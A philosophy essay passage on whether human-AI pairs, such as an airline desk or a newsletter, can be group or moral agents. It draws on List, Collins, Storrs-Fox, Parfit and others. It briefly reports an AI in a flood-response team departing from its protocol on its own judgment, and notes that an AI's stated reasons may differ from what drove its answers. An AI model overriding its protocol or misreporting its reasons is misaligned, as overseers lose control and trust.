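Brouwer and colleagues explain what a collective believes by using the philosopher David Lewis's idea of an imaginary interpreter, who knows every physical fact about the collective and its surroundings and can process unlimited information. The interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make someone's actions as reasonable as possible, given their evidence, without contrived explanations. The beliefs and desires in the best interpretation are the ones they really have.

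An interpreter of human beings already knows roughly what counts as evidence and action, because we all have similar senses and limbs. Collectives vary much more, so the interpreter also has to work out how each one is organised. Suppose Karl buys aeroplanes for an airline and has opinions about breakfast cereal. His opinions about cereal aren't part of the airline's evidence, because nothing connects them to what the airline does. Janine's are part of it, because she runs the in-flight catering. Something can also be evidence for a collective without being anyone's opinion. If Uber installs a sensor that pings when it rains, Uber has evidence of rain even if nobody hears the ping.

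This account fits the ambulance case well, though Brouwer and colleagues don't discuss it. The desk never acts on Ana's doubts about the flight, so they are like Karl's opinions about cereal. If the interpreter attributed them to the desk, the desk would seem to be holding a plane that it expects to arrive too late. It makes more sense to say that the desk believes both P and Q and wants the patient on board.

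The theory is less helpful about whether the desk has beliefs at all. An interpreter who treated the desk as one agent when it promised the family three seats and then gave them away would find it very erratic. It would be much simpler to interpret it as two fairly sensible agents who hadn't talked to each other. List is also more cautious about interpretation in general. He thinks that successfully interpreting something as an agent is good evidence that it is one, but that to be an agent it must really have the representations, motivations and capacity to act.

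### Should we look at the members first?

In *Explaining collective agency*, Corver (2025) objects to a common version of interpretivism, which says we can treat a group as a black box and infer its beliefs from its outward behaviour. He argues that our main evidence should be the intentional states of the members who take part in the group's internal processes.

Ana's desk shows why he is right about the black box. An observer outside the office can see only a plane waiting at the gate. The desk may have concluded that P and Q are both true, or the AI may have crashed, or Ana may be holding the plane for her brother. The quickest way to find out is to ask what Ana and the AI were trying to do. Looking at the members also involves more than polling them on the conclusion. The relevant states include Ana's belief that the ambulance will arrive and her intention to follow the desk's rule. Together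 with the AI's answer, these lead to the right interpretation.

Brouwer and colleagues can agree with much of this, since their interpreter knows everything that goes on inside the group. They disagree with Corver about which of those internal facts should get priority. Corver's approach works well for a committee of people, but an electricity company's belief about a customer's bill isn't in any member's mind, so its accounting records are better evidence than its employees' thoughts. For a person and an AI, how well the approach works depends on whether the AI has intentional states. If it does, those states are part of the best evidence about the desk, though they may be hard to discover, because the reasons an AI gives aren't always what produced its answer. If it doesn't, half of the desk's judgements come from something that has no attitudes to consult. In either case, we should look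 inside the group, but we shouldn't assume that everything important there is somebody's belief.

### When the airline replaces the AI

Companies often replace AI models, sometimes within months. If Ana's desk is an agent, we need to know whether it is still the same agent after the airline installs a new model overnight.

Brouwer and colleagues analyse such changes using the philosopher Kit Fine's theory of objects and their parts. A ham sandwich consists of two slices of bread and a slice of ham in a certain arrangement. Fine calls this a *rigid embodiment* and writes it as a, b, c/R, where a, b and c are the parts and R is the relation between them. A car, by contrast, can get new tyres and still be the same car. Fine calls it a *variable embodiment*, written /F/, where F is a principle that picks out the parts and arrangement that make up the car at each moment.

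In their example, a bowling team replaces Charlie with Carl halfway through the season. Both men's points count towards the team's total because F picks out a line-up with Charlie before the change and one with Carl after it. F can also allow for changes in R, such as a new role of announcing the results, which Brouwer and colleagues say an artificial agent could fill.

They don't consider replacing an AI model, but the theory easily applies to it. Before midnight, the desk is Ana, old model/R, where R includes the rule about holding planes and the division of questions. After midnight, it is Ana, new model/R. If F picks out the first arrangement before midnight and the second afterwards, the desk has survived.

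But we can write down another principle on which the desk ceases to exist at midnight, and Fine doesn't say how to choose between the two principles. Brouwer and colleagues propose that the ideal interpreter should choose the principle that makes the collective most rational over time. If the bowling team keeps playing matches and adding up its scores after Charlie leaves, it has probably survived. They compare this to the view that a person survives as long as her psychology continues in the right way. On this approach, the desk's survival may depend more on its records than on its software.

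| What happens at midnight | Is it still the same desk? |
|---|---|
| A new model takes over, reads the log and follows the desk's earlier decisions | Yes |
| The model stays, but someone deletes the log | Only if Ana remembers the decisions and the AI accepts her account |
| A new model takes over with a different rule and ignores the log | Probably not |
| Ana goes home, and her colleague Ben takes over with the same AI, log and rule | Yes, though Ana's personal promises are still hers |
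| The airline copies the AI and the log to a second desk, run by Ben | Unclear, since both desks continue the old one |

The last case is a familiar problem for psychological theories of personal identity. Copying a person is mostly science fiction, but an airline can copy software whenever it likes. If the old desk was holding a plane, both new desks have the decision in their logs and could rationally carry it out. Brouwer and colleagues admit that rationality won't settle every detail of F. Here the airline would probably have to declare which desk is the continuation, as a league might if a bowling team split in two.

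Even with this gap, the theory gives a pair a past, which Hanson's driver and car and Floridi's networks lacked. The desk can be bound today to take account of what it decided yesterday, even though half of the desk is new.

### Three criteria for integration

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) offers criteria designed specifically for people and AI:

- *Goal alignment* means that the members pursue a common set of goals, and that the AI's objectives reliably reflect human values.
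- *Functional complementarity* means that each contributes abilities the other lacks, as when a doctor understands a patient's circumstances and an AI finds patterns in thousands of scans.
- *Stable interactivity* means that they stay reliably coupled and keep adjusting to each other in changing conditions.

According to the paper, a system that meets all three can be a collective agent without any shared consciousness. The paper also requires "strong equivalence", in which continuous feedback makes the two processes into one system.

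These criteria describe a good working relationship, which isn't quite the same as an agent. The employees in Pettit's example each oppose the sacrifice their company makes, and a company can pursue profit while most of its staff are there for the pay. Complementary abilities aren't essential either, since three judges with the same training can form a court. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) also points out that adding AI to a group doesn't necessarily make it more diverse, so we can't assume that a person and an AI will complement each other. Stability is more important, because a pair that disbands after every task has no time to build up judgements that constrain later ones.

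The paper considers the objection that such criteria count far too much as part of an agent. A scholar may rely heavily on Google and Wikipedia to write an article, but it would be absurd to say that their servers are part of her mind. The philosopher Robert Rupert made the related point that memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing, because old memories interfere with new ones but an old notebook entry doesn't interfere with the next. The paper replies that an AI, unlike a notebook, is active and changes in response to feedback. It also proposes a stricter rule, under which a component counts only if it is inseparable from the system's way of processing information and indispensable to it.

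Neither reply works very well. Search engines also respond to their users' behaviour, so requiring the tool to be active doesn't exclude Google. The stricter rule excludes too much, since Charlie was a member of the bowling team even though the team could manage without him. A better test is whether the AI settles any question that the person doesn't then decide again for herself. The scholar decides whether to believe what she reads on Wikipedia, so every judgement in her article is hers, whereas Ana doesn't decide Q again after the AI has answered it.

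The other objection comes from phenomenology and the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's work on understanding. On this view, real understanding requires two perspectives shaped by lived experience to meet and change each other. An AI has no such perspective, so a person can only use it as a tool. The paper replies that this confuses understanding one another with acting as one. A radiologist learns when an AI tends to be wrong about tumours, the AI improves through her corrections, and this mutual adjustment is enough for the two to act as one.

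The paper is right that collective agency doesn't require shared experience, as the shareholders of a large company may never meet. But mutual adjustment is too weak a substitute for shared experience. A phone keyboard learns its owner's vocabulary while she learns which of its corrections to watch for, and nobody thinks the two form an agent. The radiologist example is also awkward for the paper, which concludes that only systems with strong equivalence are collective agents but says elsewhere that medical AI lacks strong equivalence, because it can't understand a patient's feelings and background as a doctor can.

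The system's motivation is a further problem. The paper says that the human members keep control of the system's goals and can adjust the AI's behaviour to fit them. This may be wise, but it makes it harder to see what the system wants that the humans don't. In one example, a team of human operators and drones responding to a flood has to choose between evacuating people and fighting a fire. The AI departs from its protocol and puts the evacuation first. The paper attributes this choice to the system as a whole, but the AI decided by itself unless the team had some procedure that made the AI's choice the team's choice.

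### Everyday uses of AI

Most of what people do with AI fails these tests, including the least demanding ones.

| Use | Who settles what | Is the pair a group agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a chatbot for a recipe | The person decides whether to use it | No |
| Writing a letter with an AI that suggests sentences | The person accepts or rejects each one | No, the judgements are all hers |
| Approving whatever an AI proposes | The AI settles everything | No, the judgements are all the AI's |
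| Having an agent book a holiday overnight | The person sets the goal and the AI chooses the means | No, one is acting for the other |
| Reading a scan, where a doctor and an AI settle different questions under a fixed rule | Each settles one question | It can reach a judgement of its own, but this may really be the hospital's |
| Running a project for months with divided authority and a log of decisions that both follow | Each settles some questions, and earlier decisions constrain later ones | Possibly |

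The first four cases lack a division of authority that the person and the AI both respect even when they disagree. A more capable AI wouldn't fix this, because even a brilliant adviser doesn't form a group agent with a person who makes all the decisions herself, or with one who makes none.

The scan case comes closer to group agency, since a doctor and an AI can reach a verdict that neither would have reached alone, just as Ana and her AI did. But if the hospital wrote the rule, chose the AI and decides what happens to the patient, we can explain the verdict by the hospital's beliefs and aims. Brouwer and colleagues allow a smaller collective agent to exist inside a larger one, so the pair might still qualify. It would need aims that it pursues from one scan to the next.

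A long project is the most promising case. Suppose Maya and an AI agent produce a local newsletter together. She decides what is newsworthy, the AI decides whether the evidence is good enough to print, and neither overrules the other. After a year, the newsletter has a policy on anonymous sources that grew out of dozens of decisions and that neither would have chosen from scratch. Both apply it to new stories. Readers can predict what the newsletter will print better from this policy than from Maya's opinions or the AI's. The newsletter has a view of the world, some aims and a way of acting on them, and it could survive the replacement of the model. A sceptic could still say that all the aims are really Maya's, and this would be hard to deny if she could drop the policy whenever she wanted.

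Ana's desk, as it runs in the original case, isn't a group agent. It has no procedure for reconciling her promise with the AI's standing rule, so it has no single view about the family's three seats. The airline could fix this with a rule that Ana settles which seats the desk has promised, the AI settles who has the greatest medical need, and the desk fills only the seats it hasn't promised. Then the desk would have a single view about who should fly, and Ana and the AI might both disagree with it.

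## Can the composite be a moral agent if the AI in it is not?

Under the revised rule, Ana's desk would have a single view about who should fly, but that wouldn't be enough to make it a moral agent. A chess program also has a view about where to put its bishop, yet it has no moral obligations. To be a moral agent, the desk would have to recognise and respond to moral reasons. Ana can do that, but if the AI can't, it isn't obvious whether the two of them together can. PhilEvents' *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the announcement of a July 2025 conference, asked more generally how AI members might affect a group's obligations and moral responsibility.

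If the AI is not a moral agent, the person has to supply what it lacks. This is the opposite of Mari's case, in which the shirt gave her the impulse control she lacked.

### Three standards

Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, lists several things that moral agency involves, including bearing moral reasons, reasoning about morality, acquiring duties and being blameworthy, and warns that they may not rise and fall together. For the composite, we need to separate three standards:

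- An agent is *subject to* a reason if the reason applies to it. A man asleep in a burning house has a reason to get out.
- An agent can *respond to* a reason if it can recognise the reason and act on it. The man can do this once the smoke alarm wakes him.
- An agent is *fit for blame* if anger or resentment at what it did would be appropriate. If the man gets out and deliberately leaves his flatmate asleep, he is fit for blame.

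Holding an agent-relative reason means meeting the first standard. On most views it also requires meeting the second, at least in a general way. Unlike the smoke alarm, the sleeping man has a reason to leave, because he could act on it if he woke up. Nagel's principle is about persons, who can normally act on their reasons.

The third standard is usually treated separately from whether an agent can have duties. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, takes it as established that group agents can have duties and asks whether they can be morally responsible for violating them. Collins thinks a group's decision-making procedures are enough to give it duties, but not to make it blameworthy. Himma would disagree, since he equates moral agency with accountability. But if Piovarchy and Collins are right to separate the two questions, a composite could have a reason to keep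 a promise even if nobody could properly resent it for breaking that promise.

### Does it matter who made you?

People who deny that robots can be responsible usually argue that robots lack some capacity, such as consciousness or empathy, and engineers reply that the next model will have it. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this exchange by granting the robot every capacity that moral agency requires and objecting instead to how it acquired those capacities.

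They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly remove Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now loves the long hours and, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although they no longer differ psychologically in any relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends on an agent's history.

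A robot has no earlier values for anyone to remove, but Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with values it can't get rid of. Hakli and Mäkelä compare a robot's engineers to this devil. A robot may learn a great deal that its designers didn't foresee, but it needs some built-in goal, such as a reward to maximize, before it will do anything, including learn. They contrast the robot with a man who takes over his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then has a crisis and becomes a peace activist. The robot can't give up its basic goal as the man gave up his father's values, so they conclude that it isn't responsible for actions rooted in that goal.

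But people also have goals that they didn't choose and can't shed. Most parents couldn't stop loving their children if they tried. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only some kinds of outside shaping undermine autonomy. Yet they also say that the source of such shaping needn't be an agent, which makes it hard to explain why evolution's influence on parents is harmless and an engineer's influence on a robot isn't.

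In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. Philosophers of free will have long discussed "design cases", in which someone plans an agent's character in advance, and they have several replies to the claim that such an agent isn't responsible. Gudmunsen argues that each reply allows for responsible AI, though some place much stricter limits on how designers could produce it. The argument doesn't show that anyone has produced a responsible AI.

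Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about history, their argument is mainly about blame. Suppose Beth, after the brainwashing, promises a student she will read his thesis by Friday. She has a reason to read it, and she can recognise that reason and act on it. We might hesitate to praise her for her devotion to work, but she still has to read the thesis. Similarly, an AI's engineered past might excuse it from blame without showing that it couldn't have reasons of its own. Hakli and Mäkelä use "moral agent" for something fit to bear responsibility, which takes more than the ability to recognise and respond to moral reasons.

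### The argument against hybrids

Hakli and Mäkelä also doubt that groups are responsible in their own right. People create a group for a purpose, choose how it makes decisions, and carry out its actions. A group can reach a conclusion that all its members reject, as in Pettit's example of the three employees, but only because the members have set it up to work that way. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore think the members are ultimately responsible.

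Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, turn to groups that include both people and machines. Taken together, their papers suggest the following argument:

1. Only an autonomous agent can be morally responsible.
2. A robot's engineered history deprives it of the relevant kind of autonomy.
3. If robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either.
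4. A group depends on its members for its purposes and actions, so it isn't responsible in its own right.
5. So neither the hybrid nor the robot in it is morally responsible, and any responsibility there is belongs to the human members or to other people.

The fourth step is the weakest when one member is an AI. It assumes that a group acts only through the intentional actions of its human members. But as Hakli and Mäkelä themselves point out, robots can act without continuous human control. When the AI reassigns a seat while Ana is on the phone, no human member of the desk reassigns it. Ana can't control that action the way a committee's members control what the committee does.

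They could answer that the airline's managers chose the software and gave the desk its purpose. That may well make the managers responsible for something, but List doubts that such contributions always add up to enough responsibility. On his view, people answer for a group agent's action only if they knowingly and willingly carried it out, authorised it, or designed the organisation that did it. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.

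### Three bad arguments and a better one

In *Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing* (2018), Hakli and Mäkelä distinguish three ways of arguing that humans and machines share responsibility, and argue that all three are invalid. Assigning some responsibility to the machine can be tempting when the humans' share seems too small.

The first argument, from *gradual properties*, is that abilities such as self-control come in degrees, so an AI with some of these abilities has some responsibility. But a status can depend on something gradual and still have a threshold. For example, a nine-year-old doesn't get half a vote where the voting age is eighteen.

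The second argument, from *responsibility gaps*, is that if nobody else is responsible enough, the machine must be. List accepts that both companies and AI systems could be responsible, but he rejects this argument for it. If a hurricane does enormous damage and people are responsible for very little of it, it doesn't follow that the hurricane is responsible for the rest.

The third argument is from *extended agency*. If the person and the machine did something together, as Hanson maintains, one might infer that the machine bears part of the responsibility. Van de Poel's point about legs, that a part needn't have every property of the whole, blocks only this inference from the whole to the machine. The whole could still be responsible, just as a committee can have a quorum although no member has one.

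Christian Neuhäuser proposed in 2015 that people and robots acting together can form hybrid agents that meet the conditions of moral agency. Hakli and Mäkelä report that he doubted whether robots themselves have several of the capacities that responsibility requires, such as a system for evaluating actions from a moral point of view. As relatively autonomous parts of a hybrid agent, however, the robots would carry some responsibility for what they contributed.

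Neuhäuser makes two claims, and Hakli and Mäkelä's third step contradicts only the second, which does look doubtful. If Ana's AI can't consider its actions from a moral point of view, it is hard to see what giving it a fifth of the blame would mean. But the desk could still be a moral agent if it could somehow, as a whole, consider its actions from a moral point of view.

List's conditions suggest one. He thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

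- It can make judgements about what is right and wrong, and respond appropriately to them.
- It has the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it.
- It has the control required to choose between its options.

Companies can meet the first condition by having ethics committees and compliance departments. Pettit calls such organisations *conversable*, meaning that we can challenge their actions with moral reasons and they can answer. A referee suggested to List that a company might be conversable only because its employees are. List replied that this doesn't matter, as long as the company as a whole responds. So if the family complains about its seats to the desk, and Ana can consider the complaint and change what the desk does, the desk may be conversable even if the AI isn't.

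List sees no reason in principle why an AI couldn't meet his conditions by itself, though he didn't claim in 2021 that any existing system did. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the AI or its legal representatives could be held responsible for what it does. Today's AI models can discuss the ethics of broken promises at length, so conversation is no longer the main obstacle. It is harder to establish that the moral reasons an AI gives are the ones it acts on.

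### Can the human supply the moral understanding?

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (2024), the Oxford philosopher David Storrs-Fox argues that human members can give a mixed group an understanding of morality, but that this may not be enough. The essay begins with a scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite knowing the risk. Many people contributed, but each may have been only slightly culpable. He thinks that the British state was fully culpable, and that only a group agent could have been.

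A dog that dirties the carpet isn't culpable, because it has no grasp of moral matters. Boeing does have such a grasp, because its employees can understand that the company has cut too many corners and can get it to hire better safety inspectors. If AI agents took over many of their jobs, the remaining humans could still give Boeing this grasp. But Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable for a particular action only if it was able to apply its grasp of morality to that action. A mixed group can do this only if humans play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. If they don't, the company might do something terrible without being culpable for it.

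The essay doesn't say what the appropriate part is. Storrs-Fox gave a talk in July 2025 called "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?", listed in the programme of the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025). *Peer-Reviewed Publications*, his undated list of his work, includes a paper on group agency and AI that is under revision, and one in progress with Kenneth Silver and Ziad Elsahn on corporate responsibility for AI decisions. The 2024 essay is the only published work on mixed groups in the list.

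Here is how his condition might apply to different ways of running Ana's desk.

| How the desk reassigns seats | Can it bring Ana's moral grasp to bear? |
|---|---|
| Ana reads each proposal and approves or rejects it | Yes |
| Ana approves every proposal without reading it | Yes, because she could have read them |
| Ana records which seats she has promised, and the AI has to check her list | Yes, as far as the list goes |
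| The AI acts within a second, and Ana could in theory stop it | Hardly |
| The AI follows its own rule while Ana is on the phone | No |

In the second row, the desk could have used Ana's judgement and didn't. This is a familiar kind of culpable failure, though it may be Ana's alone. The third row shows that a human needn't be involved every time the AI acts. Ana's understanding that promises matter can affect a decision the AI makes at three in the morning, provided she has already put it into the desk's rules.

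Storrs-Fox thinks mixed groups could help with responsibility gaps, since a group might be responsible for its AI member's action when no individual is. He sees this as a reason to require AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups. This requirement would help only if the humans in those groups had real influence. Otherwise it would encourage companies to include humans in name only, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold worried about.

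### Can the human supply the remorse?

Collins thinks that being blameworthy takes feeling as well as understanding. If the ability to make moral judgements, together with information and control, were enough, today's complex machines could be blameworthy. Collins thinks they aren't, because they aren't sentient, and gives three reasons why sentience matters:

- Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that killer robots can't be responsible for war crimes because punishment has to be able to make its target suffer, and Collins says much the same about blame.
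- One function of blame is to make its target feel remorse.
- According to David Shoemaker, we can blame only what we could forgive, and we can forgive only what could sincerely feel remorse.

Collins therefore requires *moral self-awareness*, a felt awareness that one has done wrong, is doing wrong or will do wrong. A group has no feelings apart from its members', but Collins thinks it can acquire this awareness from a member who feels "I did wrong", with "I" meaning the group. The member must feel this within the remit of her role, because of her role, while performing it, and from the group's point of view.

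In Collins's example, a university falls in the international rankings. A lecturer who privately doesn't care about rankings may still feel humiliated as a member of staff. The feeling is in the lecturer, but the concern about rankings comes from the university, so Collins attributes the humiliation to the university. But the lecturer's hunger can't be attributed to the university, because being hungry isn't part of the job.

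One might object that this counts a single feeling twice. Collins agrees that there is only one feeling, which occurs in the lecturer. But humiliation also includes beliefs and preferences, and because these are the university's, Collins treats the whole emotion as the university's. How convincing this is depends on the purpose of blame. If blame is supposed to make a group recognise its wrongdoing and change, it may be enough for someone to feel remorse on the group's behalf and have the power to change it. If blame is supposed to make the wrongdoer suffer, the lecturer still does the suffering, even if the emotion belongs to the university.

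Some philosophers require less. Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, notes that we also resent "aberrant groups", which lack one or more of the capacities that most theories require of a responsible group. If that resentment is appropriate, a composite might be blameworthy even if it can't feel remorse. But our reactions aren't always a reliable guide, since people also get angry with objects such as printers. Altehenger and Menges, in *The point of blaming AI systems*, ask whether it makes sense to blame AI itself. If it does, a composite's blameworthiness may not depend on its human member.

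Collins's account implies that once the last human had left Brouwer and colleagues' fully automated Starbucks, the company could no longer be blameworthy for how it expanded into Namibia. It could still have duties, because Collins thinks these depend on its decision-making procedures. This result is strange, but less so if we distinguish the three standards.

### Is one human enough?

Collins requires only that "a member" have the right feeling, and nothing in Storrs-Fox's argument rules out a group with one human. But moral understanding has to come in time to affect the action, while remorse can come afterward. If Ana learns in the morning what the AI did overnight, she can still feel remorse on the desk's behalf, but it is too late for her understanding to affect what the AI did. So one person can supply the remorse during office hours, but she can supply the understanding only for actions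 that she or her rules can influence in time.

If Ana supplies everything the AI lacks, we might as well blame Ana alone. Storrs-Fox considers a similar suggestion about large companies, that we should blame the human members as a group. He replies that the human members may not form a group agent. The left-handed employees of a company don't usually form one, and they wouldn't become one if AI replaced all the right-handed employees. But this reply doesn't work for a pair, because removing the AI leaves Ana, who is already a moral agent.

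In most cases, calling the composite a moral agent adds nothing. If Ana carelessly lets the AI give away the family's seats, she is at fault, and her remorse is about what she did. Saying that the desk feels remorse too would be another way of describing hers.

Maya's newsletter is a better candidate, because its policy on anonymous sources isn't simply hers. Suppose the newsletter follows this policy and prints a false accusation against a shopkeeper. Maya had some doubts about the source, but judging the evidence was the AI's job, so she didn't mention them. She may blame herself for keeping quiet, but that is a smaller fault than publishing the accusation.

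Now suppose Maya retires, and Leo takes over with the same AI, archive and policy. When the shopkeeper complains, Leo reads the archive and is ashamed of what the newsletter did. He hasn't done anything wrong himself, and his shame isn't about Maya's silence, because he doesn't know about it. On Collins's account, the shame can be the newsletter's. Leo can act on it by printing an apology and changing the policy.

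The newsletter decided to print the story, so it differs from a house, which decides nothing. A sceptic could still compare Leo to someone who inherits a house and apologises to the neighbours for the hedge, which doesn't make the house a moral agent. But if we accept that the newsletter is a group agent, the shame Leo feels belongs to the newsletter rather than to Leo, Maya or the AI. A human still has to feel that shame, but it can be someone who wasn't there when the story went out.

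## Can a group have constraints and partialities of its own?

Maya's newsletter may owe the shopkeeper an apology, but it has no children or friends to favour. Its members may have both, so we might look for a group's partialities in those of its members. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes two parents who can't communicate. Each can either benefit their own child or give the other's child a somewhat larger benefit. Parfit gave no figures, but suppose the benefits are 1 and 2.

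| | You favour your child | You favour my child |
|---|---|---|
| I favour my child | Mine gets 1, yours gets 1 | Mine gets 3, yours gets 0 |
| I favour your child | Mine gets 0, yours gets 3 | Mine gets 2, yours gets 2 |

Whatever you do, my child gets 1 more if I favour her, and the same is true for you and your child. So if each parent ought to do what is best for their own child, both should favour their own, and each child gets 1. If both did the opposite, each child would get 2. Parfit calls this an *Each-We Dilemma*, because each parent does what is best for their own child, but together they do worse for both children. The dilemma can't arise if morality gives the parents a common aim. Parents who cared equally about both children would each choose the benefit of 2.

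The problem can arise wherever morality gives different people different duties, not only with duties to children. Suppose two people can each either keep one promise of their own or enable the other to keep two. If both put their own promises first, each keeps one promise when each could have kept two.

Parfit concludes that what we ought to do together can differ from what each of us ought to do according to common-sense morality. He would revise common-sense morality so that, in these cases, we should all ideally do what would better achieve each person's own moral aims. Each parent should then benefit the other's child. An egoist in a similar dilemma needn't revise his theory, because egoism is about what is rational for one individual. But on most views a moral theory has to cover how we should all act, and it does this poorly if everyone's children are worse off when we all follow it.

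Parfit's complaint is that each parent does worse at the aim they have under common-sense morality. This doesn't assume consequentialism, he replies, because the complaint isn't about the total amount of good. Adams (1989) strongly disagreed that common-sense morality fails in its own terms. Parfit's argument is strongest when the parents can talk. Common-sense morality then requires each to promise not to favour their own child if the other promises the same, because that is the best they can do for their own child. If they can't talk, a mother who favours her son can fairly say that she did the best she could for him.

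The parents can adopt this joint policy without being a group agent, but the policy is still partial. Suppose they could instead give two strangers' children a benefit of 5 each, an option that isn't in Parfit's case. His revision wouldn't require them to, because it applies only when everyone in the group does better by their own aims. The parents therefore still favour their two children over everyone else's, though neither now favours their own child over the other's.

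Parfit adds that people who act for others, such as lawyers, can face the same dilemma. Personal AI agents are in much the same position, though he wasn't writing about AI. Suppose two stranded travellers each have an agent that puts its own user first. Each agent can either get its user home one day sooner or release a booking that would get the other user home two days sooner. If both agents choose the first option, both users get home a day later than if both had released their bookings. The agents can message each other, so they have a better chance of making a deal than the parents in Parfit's example did.

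### Doing one's part

In *Three Conceptions of Group-Based Reasons*, Woodard (2017) asks when someone has a reason to do her part in something good that a group could do. For example, Sereeta votes for the Purple Party because she thinks it would form the best government, though she knows it will lose in her constituency. Her vote won't achieve anything, but her reason is that the voters could elect the party and voting for it is her part in that. Woodard calls this a *group-based reason*, which comes from the merits of the whole pattern of action rather than from the difference her own act makes.

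Whether Sereeta really has such a reason depends on what the other members of the group have to be like. Woodard distinguishes three conceptions:

- On the *agency-first* conception, she has one only if the others would do their parts with the intentions and other attitudes that make a group an agent.
- On the *behaviour-first* conception, the others only have to do their parts, whatever their intentions.
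- On the *powers-first* conception, it is enough that they could do their parts, even if they won't.

Sereeta can have a group-based reason only under the last conception. Woodard compares the three conceptions using a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose Hi or Lo. The best result is for both to choose Hi, the next best is for both to choose Lo, and the worst is for them to choose differently. Paddy plays with three different partners, and the table shows whether he can have a group-based reason to choose Hi under each conception.

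| Paddy's partner | Agency-first | Behaviour-first | Powers-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy, who cooperates and chooses Hi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eddy*, who wants to spoil the result but reasons so badly that he reliably does what Eddy would | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compo, who always chooses the opposite of what Paddy chooses | No | No | Yes |

Woodard defends the powers-first conception. If Paddy has a group-based reason when he plays with Eddy, he shouldn't lose it just because Eddy* does the same thing for a strange reason. Compo is a harder case, since nothing Paddy does will help. But suppose you are about to buy a lampshade and discover that it is made of human skin. Another buyer is waiting, so your refusal won't change anything, yet you surely have a reason to refuse. Woodard hopes group-based reasons can explain this, because refusing is your part in a pattern in which nobody buys such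 things. If they can, they could also help explain some constraints.

The obvious objection is that this is reckless. It might be good if everyone drove on the other side of the road, but nobody should start doing it alone. Woodard replies that we also have ordinary reasons, based on what our own acts will cause, and that the reason not to cause a crash easily outweighs the reason to switch sides. That seems right, though it still leaves us with some very weak reasons. If my neighbours could fix my fence but have no intention of coming, I apparently still have some reason to open the door and stand aside for them.

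Eddy* is a useful model for AI, though none of this was written with AI in mind. If Woodard is right about him, Ana can have a group-based reason to do her part alongside an AI whose intentions are nothing like hers. But Woodard's group-based reasons are always reasons for individual members, so Ana's having one doesn't show that the group has a reason too.

### What two people ought to do together

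Blomberg and Petersson argue in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* that an obligation can belong to two people together. In their main example, one child is in the first room of a burning building and two are in the second. Agnetha can break in and Benny has a fire extinguisher, but they can rescue anyone only if both go to the same room, and they have no chance to talk. Agnetha and Benny clearly ought to save the two children.

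Agnetha cannot easily reach this conclusion by asking what she ought to do. She should go wherever Benny goes, and he should go wherever she goes, so they are in a Hi-Lo game with children's lives at stake. If she treats his choice as a coin toss, going to the second room would save one child on average and going to the first would save half a child, so she should choose the second. But Benny can do the same calculation, so she should expect him to choose the second room too, which contradicts her assumption that his choice is a coin toss.

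If she asks what *we* ought to do, the answer is easy. They ought to save the two children, and her part is to go to the second room. Blomberg and Petersson call this *team reasoning*. On their account, several moral agents have an obligation together to do something if and only if:

- It would bring about the morally best available outcome.
- They are able to do it together in the circumstances.
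- Each of them is able, in the circumstances, to see the situation from the group's perspective, and has at least a general ability to deliberate about what they ought to do together.

They don't have to use these abilities. Suppose each knows the other is too weak-willed to go to the second room. Going there alone would be pointless, so neither has an individual obligation to do it. Blomberg and Petersson think the pair still ought to save the children, and are jointly to blame if they don't. The pair doesn't need to be a group agent for this to be true.

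The account also allows the agent in an agent-relative reason to be a group. In another version of the case, Agnetha and Benny could each save one child alone, or together save three others. Suppose each agent morally ought to care especially about saving children herself, not just about their being saved. Someone who takes the group's perspective will then care especially that *we* save them. The same substitution would turn "I must not lie" into "we must not lie", though Blomberg and Petersson don't discuss that example.

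### Can an AI ask what "we" ought to do?

Blomberg and Petersson don't discuss AI, and they assume that every member is a moral agent with a general ability to understand moral considerations. One human can perhaps feel remorse on behalf of a whole group but can't do the team reasoning for everyone. If Ana's AI isn't a moral agent, she and the AI have no obligation together on this account, however smoothly they cooperate.

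Deliberating for a group is probably the easier part for an AI. It has to list what the members could do, find the best combination and work out its own part, which is roughly what AI agents do when they plan a job for several parties. It is less certain whether an AI can deliberate about what the members *ought* to do, because we don't know how far the moral reasons it gives are the ones it acts on.

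It is harder to say what taking the group's perspective would involve. Blomberg and Petersson compare it to switching between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in the same drawing. Circumstances usually trigger the switch, for example when people's interests depend heavily on each other, and people may not be able to control it directly. An AI could take the group's perspective if that just means evaluating options for the group and treating its own act as a component of them, but nobody knows whether it could if that requires something like an experience of "us".

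There is some evidence that AI agents consider their own part in a group effort. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) quotes the reasoning of agents choosing numbers in a group task. One agent noted that if another picked 9 or 10, its own 8 would help cover the lower numbers. That sounds like team reasoning, but the agent could also be reasoning as an individual, guessing what the others will do and filling the gap.

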